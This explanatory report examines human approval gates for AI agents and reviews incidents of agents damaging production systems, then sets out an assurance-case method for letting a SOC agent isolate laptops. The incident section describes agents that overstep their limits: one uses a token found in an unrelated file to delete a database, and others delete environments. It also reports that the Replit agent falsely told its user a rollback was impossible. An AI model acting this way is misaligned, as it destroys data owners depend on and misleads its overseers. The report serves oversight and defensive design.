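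These numbers are probably worse than an organisation would see among its own experts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing at stake, while an engineer who would have to answer for an outage has a strong reason to read the request. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its automated check as the default in Claude Code. An independent test with analysts working in a SOC would be better evidence. But the result is clear enough that an organisation shouldn't assume its approval gates work until it has tested them.

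Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was as serious as damage to a production system, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

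The automated check did worse on mistakes that agents made in real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed an action, the check had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

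Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch dangerous requests in practice. Anthropic warns against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The comparison with the paid testers shows only that the check is better than careless review. A company can use fixed rules and an automated check to handle most requests, so an analyst has time to review the few that remain.

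People may also review larger requests more closely. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Programmers may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people think about a request when it contains a real choice. A SOC agent could therefore propose one response, such as isolating three named laptops and ending two named sign-in sessions, instead of sending five separate requests. As with a cloud change plan, the approval would cover only the listed steps.

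### What a reviewer needs to see

In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), Okada, Oba and Yanai of Panasonic studied what makes a report on a security alert useful. They reviewed 13 sets of public guidelines and interviewed 15 people who write, review or approve such reports. The interviewees wanted a clear conclusion, specific next steps in order of priority, and an explanation of the business impact. They also wanted accurate facts, with any assumptions stated, and local context such as what the affected machine is for.

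The study is about reports, but the same information would help a reviewer who has two minutes to decide on an approval request. For the clerk's laptop, a good request might read: "Isolate LT-0417, an accounts clerk's laptop, for four hours. An unknown program ran at 02:00, and someone signed in to the clerk's mailbox from abroad at 02:10. The clerk can't process invoices until we release the laptop. We are assuming the clerk isn't travelling." The last sentence may be the most useful, because the reviewer can check it against the clerk's calendar.

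Analysts often recognize a model's mistakes from local knowledge. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026), a SOC manager reports that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Without the backup schedule, large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. An analyst at that company could dismiss the alert in seconds, but an analyst at an outside firm that monitors many companies might approve a request to block the transfer. The request should therefore include the machine's role and any scheduled work.

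Practitioners in the same study disagree about whether the model should also explain its reasoning. Many want reasons and sources so they can check its conclusions. One security engineer warned that a model's explanation can be convincing even when its conclusion is wrong, which makes the reviewer more likely to approve a mistake.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its automated check and removed the agent's explanations from the input, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The explanations therefore can't lead the check to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the check worse at recognising when the agent had overstepped. The finding may not apply to people, but a SOC could easily try a similar arrangement. The approval screen would show the action, the target and the original log entries first, and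 the agent's argument only if the reviewer asks for it.

### What SOC staff say they would delegate

People's impressions of a tool can differ from its measured effect. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), a Microsoft trial, 99% of the participants who used the assistant agreed it made them more productive, but they overestimated how much time it saved them. Interviews are better for learning what people fear and which work they would hand over.

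Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and published the results in August. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to test them. All had used language models before, and most worked in Western Europe. People who volunteered may be more interested in language models than their colleagues are, and those interviewed earliest were describing models that are now nearly two years old.

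The participants were most willing to delegate language tasks. They valued help with incident reports, summaries of news about attackers, and logs from unfamiliar equipment. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic report writing at the time of the interview and later put it into regular use. Most participants rejected language models for central security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

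Opinions on automated response were more divided. One analyst thought acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chiefs argued that the number of alerts makes automation unavoidable. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed an application to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which occur when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

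Another analyst considered automated actions too risky. A SOC manager worried that a wrong decision could isolate a critical server or block a legitimate business partner. A security chief asked who would be responsible if the model made a mistake, and doubted that a customer hit by ransomware would accept the technology as an excuse.

The two sides are partly talking about different targets. A rule that lets the agent lock ordinary accounts but requires approval for servers is compatible with both views. The policy would also need a deadline for reviewing each lock, because "the next day" is too late for some accounts.

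Managers tended to emphasise the value of automation, while analysts emphasised the need to check it, although Thurner and colleagues didn't design their study to compare roles. The difference may reflect their responsibilities, since managers answer for the backlog of alerts and analysts answer for alerts closed by mistake. A company that asks only its managers is therefore likely to get a more favourable picture of automation.

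Participants worried about over-reliance more than any other risk, including the model's own mistakes. They attributed it to time pressure, fatigue, convincing but wrong explanations, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine contributes to a decision. They also expected inexperienced analysts to trust the model more than senior analysts do. This is a problem because many think junior staff benefit most from a model, while some think only experts can reliably spot its errors.

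Most participants wanted a model to err on the side of false positives, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a missed attack. This is sound advice for triage, as long as the extra alerts don't exhaust the analysts, but an agent that applied the same bias to containment would disconnect healthy servers. An organisation should set separate thresholds for triage and containment, even if the same model makes both judgements.

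Forum discussions show a similar pattern in a larger group. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters mostly described using the models to support their own decisions. They less often described triage systems with human review, and only rarely an agent that handles an incident from start to finish alone. Tools built for security were more strongly associated with the more autonomous uses than general chatbots were.

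The 892 posts aren't a representative sample. They came from 76 discussions, and 863 of them appeared in a single forum. Nath and colleagues couldn't verify what jobs the posters held, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post. Even the most recent posts are more than a year old, so the sample is a poor guide to how many SOCs use autonomous agents today.

### Where stated caution and behaviour differ

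Practitioners describe themselves as more cautious than some of the records suggest.

| Subject | What practitioners say | What others do, or they themselves admit |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a model's work | Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants want a person to verify it before it takes effect | A few of them admit that they don't always check, and Claude Code users approve 97% of actions |
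| Letting an agent act alone | Posters on Reddit rarely describe it | Experienced Claude Code users switch off approvals in over 40% of sessions |
| Keeping data private | Almost all of Thurner and colleagues' participants consider hosting the model themselves an easy protection against leaks | 19 of the 25 report using commercial cloud models in their SOC |
| Giving the model company knowledge | Nearly all suggest supplying it with relevant documents for each question | One reports doing so |

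The first two rows compare SOC staff mainly with programmers, who usually have less to lose from a wrong action, so SOC analysts might be much less willing to switch off approvals. The last two rows are stronger evidence of a gap because they compare a group's recommendations with its own practice. Cost and a lack of expertise may explain that gap just as well as carelessness. Participants felt considerable pressure to adopt language models quickly, so some may have started before the protections they recommend were ready.

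Many organisations in the CoreView survey held back Microsoft's Copilot for fear of leaks, but their data may still reach language models. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forward company data to their private email accounts and paste it into ChatGPT. The company's own AI logs would not record this, so a low query count could mean that staff avoid language models or that they use them elsewhere.

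Programmers often weaken approval rules when the requests become tiresome. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any command. Anthropic's automated mode now ignores such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass its check. In a SOC or a cloud team, the people who receive approval requests shouldn't be able to change the rules that trigger them.

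A SOC manager in the interview study described how review can disappear without any rule change. After finding that a model works in daily life, staff skip the review of one security decision, then another, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A SOC could check for this by recording how long each approval took and whether the reviewer opened the evidence. A three-second approval may be reasonable for the fortieth copy of the same fraudulent invoice, but not for a request to disconnect the payment server.

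## Reported cases of damage by agents and by ordinary automation

Agents have also done serious damage without asking anyone for approval. In several cases, the owner later published a detailed account. These accounts can show which permission allowed the damage and which barrier was missing, and they cover live systems, which experiments avoid. They can't show how often agents cause damage, and their authors usually have a reason to blame someone else.

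### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence the next day:

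1. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.
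4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in the account.
5. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database. Its backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could still find was three months old. When customers came to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

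Accounts differ on what PocketOS had asked the agent to do. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the company used the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Crane places the task in staging. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The accounts are compatible, because the task was in staging but the computer held a production token that any program running on it could have used.

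Many headlines were about the agent's "confession". When Crane asked it for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such a reply afterwards from the conversation and would probably produce something plausible whatever the cause. The rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, but doesn't cover storage, so an agent could have followed it exactly and still deleted the volume.

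Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively an administrator's key, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. As he describes them, these tokens restrict where a program can act more than what it can do there. PocketOS presumably needed its token for production domains, and a token limited to production could still have been used to delete the production volume. Only Railway's sign-in scheme for outside applications offered finer permissions.

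Railway already had the safeguard that would have helped most, which was to keep a volume's data for 48 hours after someone deleted it through the website. The safeguard didn't cover requests sent by programs through the API, the interface for software, so those deletions were immediate. People had the same problem with the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports having deleted the wrong volume, which held production data, on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that the API request deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The agent at PocketOS sent the same kind of request eleven days after the customer's deletion.

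### Whether PocketOS got its data back

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive recovered PocketOS's data within 30 minutes once he found out, and the chief executive confirmed this. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces Crane's follow-up post announcing the recovery. Crane's first post had said that PocketOS was working from a three-month-old copy and that after more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. Techzine still reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. The later statements are better evidence than the first post, because Crane was angry with Railway and had no reason to exaggerate its success.

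Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

The 30 minutes covers only the restoration. Crane publicly messaged the provider's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, yet PocketOS was without its recent data from Friday afternoon until Sunday. By then its customers had lost a Saturday's work. Although the data came back, the deletion was not reversible, because nobody undid it before it led to serious harm. A small company also can't count on its provider's chief executive to step in, as PocketOS's did after Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views.

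A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now covers deletions through the API. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. But if an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on Friday and the company is closed until Monday morning, the 48 hours will run out before anyone notices.

Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through it. Even if that is true, the connection protects a company only if the agent can't reach a token with broader access. The agent at PocketOS used the old interface because a file on the computer contained a token for it.

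### Four more losses

Replit is a service that builds applications from a user's descriptions, and Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. The other two cases involve Anthropic's models.

| Case | Permission the agent held | Missing barrier | Time to harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Changing the live database | A separate test database | Not public | The user rolled the database back |
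| Kiro, December 2025 | Everything the engineer's role allowed | A second person's approval | Not public | The service was down for 13 hours |
| Course platform, February 2026 | Running Terraform and AWS commands in production | Deletion protection and a check of the targets | About an hour into the session | AWS restored the data after 24 hours |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Full access to the live database | A separate test database | Ten minutes | Partial, from backups and other copies |

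The user in the Replit case was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, notes that the agent wiped the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had been instructed to observe the freeze but still had permission to make changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. After a deletion, an owner should check the storage system for surviving copies and not rely on what the agent reports.

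### Amazon's dispute about Kiro

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the Kiro case. By their account, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the agent had its operator's permissions and that the engineer did not need the usual approval from a second person.

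A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters, but Amazon rejects the explanation. In a public statement, the company attributes the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It calls the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, the service was AWS Cost Explorer in one of the two regions in mainland China.

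Both explanations can be true. The role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as a repair. An engineer with the same role might have looked for a smaller fix or made the same mistake. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the article includes no figures. A useful comparison would measure outages per change for agents and engineers doing similar work, over many changes. If engineers cause one outage in 10,000 changes and an agent has made 500 changes without causing any, the agent's true rate could still be up to about 60 times the engineers' rate, at 95% confidence.

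The argument about blame matters less for prevention. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would help whether the mistake originated with the agent or the engineer.

The employees also mentioned an earlier outage linked to another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and in its public statement it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The incident can't be counted as a second confirmed case because no account of it has been published.

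### A Terraform command with the wrong record

The best-documented infrastructure case comes from Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for data engineering courses. Fortune (2026) reported it independently, and Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a timeline. He was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he put them in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

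Terraform keeps a state file, its record of the resources it has created. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer.

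The agent unpacked that file and replaced the current state file with it, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would use "terraform destroy", because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. The command would have removed the duplicates if the newer state file had still been in place, but with the old one it deleted the live platform, including the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of student work, as well as the automatic backups.

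Grigorev was watching the agent, found its reason logical and let the command run. An approval gate that showed him only this explanation would probably have failed too. A list of the objects that Terraform was about to delete would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake, because it would have included the course database.

AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after its deletion. He had upgraded his support contract to get faster help, which added about 10% to his bill. He now runs every destructive command himself and keeps backups outside Terraform. An automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database each night and checks that it can be read.

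### A comparison that erased a database

The Claude Opus 5 case comes from a developer's Reddit post, so it is less certain. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) describes a personal website whose owner had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure.

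Prisma's "migrate diff" command compares two versions of a database's structure and may need a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it empties before each use. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied that database and rebuilt its 22 tables from outdated instructions, which left two tables missing. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, who recovered part of the content from backups and other sources.

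A rule blocking commands with names like "delete" or "destroy" would have missed this command, but an account without permission to change data would have stopped it. An operation that sounds like inspection can damage or destroy data, as happened to the database in the cloud repair experiments.

Madden, who writes for the company behind Prisma, says that the tool was designed to empty the shadow database and that it does so without asking for confirmation. He argues that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. His article promotes a new version without shadow databases, which gives him a reason to emphasize the tools' role. But he is also admitting a flaw in his company's older product, whose documentation could only warn users about the danger. He acknowledges that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

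### Two failures without a language model

Ordinary automation has caused far larger outages. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs with deep privileges on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new attack methods. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis found a fault in the program that checks updates before release. The company had also sent the update to all its customers at once instead of testing it on a few first.

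CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. Withdrawing it didn't repair most of them, because they crashed again before they could download anything. Staff had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, which took some organisations days.

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB through a directory of network addresses, which an automatic system keeps up to date. According to AWS, one copy of this system was running late and installed an outdated list of addresses, which another copy then deleted while clearing away old lists. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB in AWS's northern Virginia region, and the automation could not repair the entry.

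Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours, but faults in dependent services lasted much longer. The Financial Times reported that the whole outage lasted 15 hours and that ChatGPT was among the services taken offline. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

The late copy had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time the copy acted. An approved change plan can also be out of date by the time it is carried out.

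### What is special to an agent

In these failures, as in the agent cases, a program with valid permissions did damage faster than anyone could intervene, and the repair took much longer. The remedies aren't specific to AI. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, and AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide while it worked on a fix. Railway's delay and Amazon's second reviewer would also protect against a careless engineer or a badly written script.

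Unlike a script, an agent can find another way when its first attempt fails. A script for managing domains contains one token and a fixed set of commands, and it stops with an error if its login fails. The agent at PocketOS looked for a different token and used it for something nobody had planned. A review of what an agent might do therefore has to cover everything allowed by its credentials and any others it can find.

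Error messages can also lead an agent past a safeguard. Madden points out that some database tools block a dangerous command but name the override option in the same message. A person who sees the message may stop to think, and a script ignores it unless programmed to respond, but an agent whose task is to make the command succeed is likely to try the option. In another case Madden cites, a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to production.

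Ordinary bugs are easier to correct than an agent's behavior. CrowdStrike could reproduce the crash, fix its update checker and confirm that it now rejected the faulty file. After the PocketOS deletion, nobody could change a line in the model and be sure that it would never again use a token it happened to find, so Railway and PocketOS can only change what the next agent can reach.

Agents can also report problems to users, but their reports can be wrong. In the Opus 5 case, the agent reported the loss within minutes, while a script might have continued silently. The Replit agent gave its user false information about the rollback.

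The agents in these cases caused far less harm than CrowdStrike did, but this doesn't show that agents are safer. Each agent worked for a single company and could damage only what its credentials let it reach, whereas CrowdStrike's update system reached customers all over the world. A SOC agent with authority over every computer in a company falls between the two. Its worst mistake might resemble the CrowdStrike outage inside one organisation, with every laptop offline at once and too few people to reconnect them. A daily limit on how many computers the agent can isolate protects against this in the same way as a staged release.

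### Why 188 cases don't give a failure rate

Several organisations collect incidents of this kind. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits from a large and alarming number. The cases may still be real, but the total depends on where Cyera looked, what it accepted as damage and whether it counted duplicate reports separately.

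Even a perfect list would not give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires knowing how often agents did similar work without causing damage. If the 188 cases came from a million operations that could have destroyed something, agents caused damage about once in 5,300 operations. If they came from a billion, the rate was about once in 5.3 million. In the earlier example of deleting old backups, letting an agent act alone made sense only if it made fewer than one error in 400,000 deletions, so the first rate would be too high and the second would be low enough.

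The count of cases is also incomplete. Four of the five agent cases described here became public because the person affected wrote about them, and the fifth because employees talked to a newspaper. Most companies have good reasons to keep quiet about such a loss. If one in twenty cases becomes public, 188 known cases would mean about 3,800 in total. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it may change when the subject is in the news.

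A rising count could therefore mean that agents are making more mistakes, that more companies are using them, or that victims are more willing to report incidents.

Collections can also get the facts of a case wrong. The AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports, records that Railway helped to recover the PocketOS data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" for the same event. Anyone who relied on that summary would count a permanent loss that both parties say did not happen. Combining the two collections without comparing entries would also count PocketOS twice.

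Incident collections are much better for identifying ways to fail than for estimating how often each failure happens. One credible case is enough to prove that an agent working in staging can use a forgotten token to reach production. A company can then search its own computers for such tokens, even if it doesn't know how often this happens elsewhere.

### From coding agents to security agents and copilots

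All five agent cases involve coding agents or similar development tools. These agents often run on a developer's computer, where they can execute almost any command and read files that may contain credentials. The findings apply most directly to cloud governance, because a housekeeping agent uses the same commands on the same kinds of resources. Kiro deleted the environment while changing a live service, a task close to the work of a cloud repair agent.

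A SOC agent with a few fixed tools, such as log search and laptop isolation, is less exposed because it can't use a token it finds in a log. But some SOC agents can run scripts on the machines they investigate. They may come across more credentials than a coding agent does, because they read files and command histories where employees sometimes leave passwords. These agents need a network rule that limits which systems they can contact, because restricting an agent's own account doesn't stop it from using someone else's.

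The most common error by SOC agents is closing a real attack as harmless, and the five cases provide almost no evidence about it. If such an error comes to light, the company may describe the result as a break-in rather than an agent's mistake. The lack of well-known SOC cases is therefore weak evidence that these agents are safe. The five cases also involved no attacker, whereas SOC agents routinely read text that attackers can influence.

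Enterprise copilots usually have no permission to delete a production database. Their most typical serious failure is disclosing information, as in the EchoLeak attack, and a delay before deletion doesn't prevent that. The lesson from PocketOS that applies most closely to copilots is that ordinary documents can contain credentials. If an administrator once emailed a password to a colleague, a copilot that searches the colleague's mailbox can retrieve it. This does little harm while the copilot can only write a summary for that colleague. If the company later gives the copilot a tool for sending requests to other systems, the password may give it access that nobody meant to grant.

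## What an organisation should show before it lets an agent act alone

A company can't learn from incident reports how often its own agent will make mistakes, so it has to collect that evidence itself before granting a permission. It can organise the evidence as an assurance case, a written argument that makes one specific claim and supports each part of it with evidence. The example here is a fictional company with 5,000 staff laptops. Its SOC isolates about 1,000 of them a year and wants an agent to do this without asking for approval.

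### The claim

Nobody can test a claim like "the agent is reliable". The company's claim could instead read:

"The agent isolates a device only if the asset register lists it as a staff laptop and two independent detections agree. Each isolation lasts at most four hours, and the agent isolates at most five laptops per incident and twenty per day. Fewer than 2 in 100 isolations affect a laptop without an intruder, and the SOC reconnects such a laptop within 30 minutes of a complaint."

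The 2% limit allows up to 20 wrong isolations a year. It is stricter than cost alone would justify, because employees whose laptops are repeatedly isolated by mistake will look for ways around the security software. In the earlier cost example, isolating a laptop was worthwhile even when most isolations were wrong.

The claim doesn't cover attacks that the agent misses. If the agent doesn't isolate a laptop, the alert goes to an analyst as before, so a miss makes the company no worse off. This holds only if the agent isn't allowed to close alerts and analysts don't assume that a laptop is clean because the agent didn't isolate it. Letting the agent close alerts would need its own assurance case.

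### Running the agent in shadow mode

The organisation should first run the agent in shadow mode on every live alert. It should hide the agent's proposals from the analysts on duty, because seeing them could influence the analysts' decisions.

The analysts' decisions are also an unreliable standard for judging the agent. A tired analyst may isolate a harmless laptop, and an agent that makes the same mistake will appear to be right. For each isolation the agent proposes, someone who hasn't seen the agent's or the analyst's decision should examine the laptop and determine whether it was compromised. The agent should also decide at the time of the alert, because if the company replays the alert a week later, the agent may see log entries that arrived late, which would make it look better than it is.

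Suppose the agent proposes 380 isolations in 20 weeks and the reviewers find two of them wrong. In one case, the agent mistook a new remote-support tool for an attack. In the other, it chose a laptop that had recently received an infected machine's network address. The observed error rate is about 0.5%.

Shadow mode can't show how the agent responds to the results of its own actions. An isolated laptop stops sending most of its usual traffic, and the agent might misread the drop and take a harsher step. The company should add a few weeks in which the agent isolates a laptop only after an analyst approves. This period tests the commands and the follow-up, but it is weak evidence of the agent's judgement, since analysts may approve almost everything.

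### How many trials are enough

The true error rate may be higher than the rate in a trial. The calculation is simplest for a trial without errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability that the agent gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows what this means for the company's 1,000 isolations a year.

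| Claim about the error rate | Trials needed, with no errors | Time to collect them | Errors the claim still allows in 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 11 days | 500 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 16 weeks | 50 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 years | 5 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 years | Fewer than 1 |

If the trial contains errors, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. Two errors in 380 isolations give an upper bound of about 1.7%. This supports the company's claim of "below 2%" but not "below 1%", even though the observed rate was half a percent. To claim "below 1%", the SOC would need about 630 isolations in total without a third error, which would take another 13 weeks.

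The company has to fix the length of the trial and the version of the agent in advance. If engineers adjust the prompt after each error and rerun the same 380 cases until the agent passes them all, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next 380.

### Repeated alerts and attackers

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of future work, but a SOC's alerts are often neither. A faulty detection rule can flag the same new program on 25 laptops, and the agent will probably judge all 25 alike. If 300 clean isolations came from only 12 such incidents, the company may have only 12 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 22% instead of 1%. The company should calculate the bound by incident as well as by laptop, and use the higher one.

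Attackers make the calculation even less reliable because they can choose which cases the agent sees. An agent might be wrong about one laptop in a thousand during ordinary work, but an attacker who finds a log entry that fools it can plant that entry repeatedly, and the agent could then be wrong every time. Even without an attacker, a trial in spring would miss the many false alarms that big software rollouts cause in autumn.

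### Why rare disasters need barriers

Suppose the company could tolerate the agent disconnecting the payment server at most once in a million isolations. As with deleting old backups, no realistic trial could demonstrate this, because it would take three million isolations without that error, or 3,000 years at this SOC. The company therefore needs a barrier that prevents the agent from disconnecting the server, whatever the model outputs.

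Testing two barriers separately can be easier than testing for one very rare event. Suppose fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's requests target a server, and the asset register mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 servers as laptops. If the two errors are unrelated, they coincide in fewer than one in a million requests. The company can test the first figure with 3,000 requests and the second by checking every server on its list.

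But the errors may be related. If the agent reads the same register, the wrong entry could lead it to propose isolating the server, and multiplying the two rates would then badly understate the danger. A second barrier that is independent of the register would be better. For example, the company could configure the security software on its servers to reject isolation commands from the agent's account.

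### Testing attacks and forbidden requests

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to test AI tools in their own environment, under realistic conditions that include noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, before using them in production. For the laptop agent, testers could plant a false instruction in a log, delay half of the records, or fake an attack on five healthy laptops. They should run each case many times, because the agent may resist a planted instruction once and follow it the next time.

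The organisation should report these results case by case. An agent that passes 39 of 40 cases has a high pass rate, but an attacker who discovers the case it fails can succeed using that case alone.

To test the barriers, staff bypass the model and send requests with the agent's credentials. They ask to isolate the payment server, a sixth laptop in one incident and a twenty-first in one day. They also try to delete a log entry, edit the asset register and raise the agent's limits. The software must reject each request and record the rejection.

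Fixed rules normally give the same answer to the same request, so one refusal by a rule is stronger evidence than one good decision by a model. The software enforcing the rules can still have gaps, so testers should repeat the forbidden requests through the security product's own console and while the policy software is restarting. They should also send two isolation requests at once when the limit allows only one more. If the software checks both requests before counting either, it will allow one too many.

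### A timed rollback drill

For the drill, the SOC isolates 20 volunteers' laptops, the agent's daily limit. Some volunteers work from home, one is on hotel Wi-Fi and another has switched the laptop off. Recovery time runs from when the employee calls the help desk to when they can work again.

Suppose 19 laptops are working again after 15 minutes, but the last takes three hours because it missed the release command. The average is about 23 minutes, but the company has failed its own test because it promised to reconnect each laptop within 30 minutes. It must fix the problem and repeat the drill, or change the claim.

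### Logs and the stop control

The company can check that the logs are complete by comparing three lists: the agent's requests, the policy decision point's approvals and the isolations recorded by the security software. An isolation that appears only on the third list was made outside the controls. An analyst who wasn't involved should also be able to explain ten past isolations from the logs alone.

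If the log doesn't explain why an agent acted, rerunning the model may not either. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). The log therefore has to record the model version, the prompt and the material the model read at the time.

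The same participants warned that isolating one host may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several tools and services. A stop control should therefore revoke the agent's credentials and cancel its pending commands. The SOC should trigger the control during a test under heavy load and measure the time until the software rejects the agent's next request. Laptops the agent has already isolated should stay isolated until an analyst checks them, because releasing them all at once could let an intruder back in.

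The SOC also has to keep working after the agent stops. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing how defence continues when AI tools fail. Analysts at the fictional company could isolate laptops by hand for one day each quarter, so that they remember how and the owner isn't afraid to stop the agent.

### The owner and the conditions for withdrawal

An agent's permission to act alone needs a named owner, such as the head of incident response, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Both must be able to withdraw it without asking the project team, which may be reluctant to admit that the agent has become unreliable. The owner should suspend the permission immediately if the agent isolates a server, gets past a limit or acts without leaving a log entry.

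The company's limit on wrong isolations has to allow for chance. Zeltser's sample entry returns the agent to human approval after two false isolations in a quarter. At this company's 250 isolations a quarter, that rule would suspend an agent with a true error rate of 1% in about 71% of quarters, although 1% is well within the claim. A limit of six errors would suspend the same agent in about 4% of quarters, and would suspend an agent with a 4% error rate in more than 90% of them. But an owner who sees three errors with the same cause should act before the sixth.

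### Changes that reopen the case

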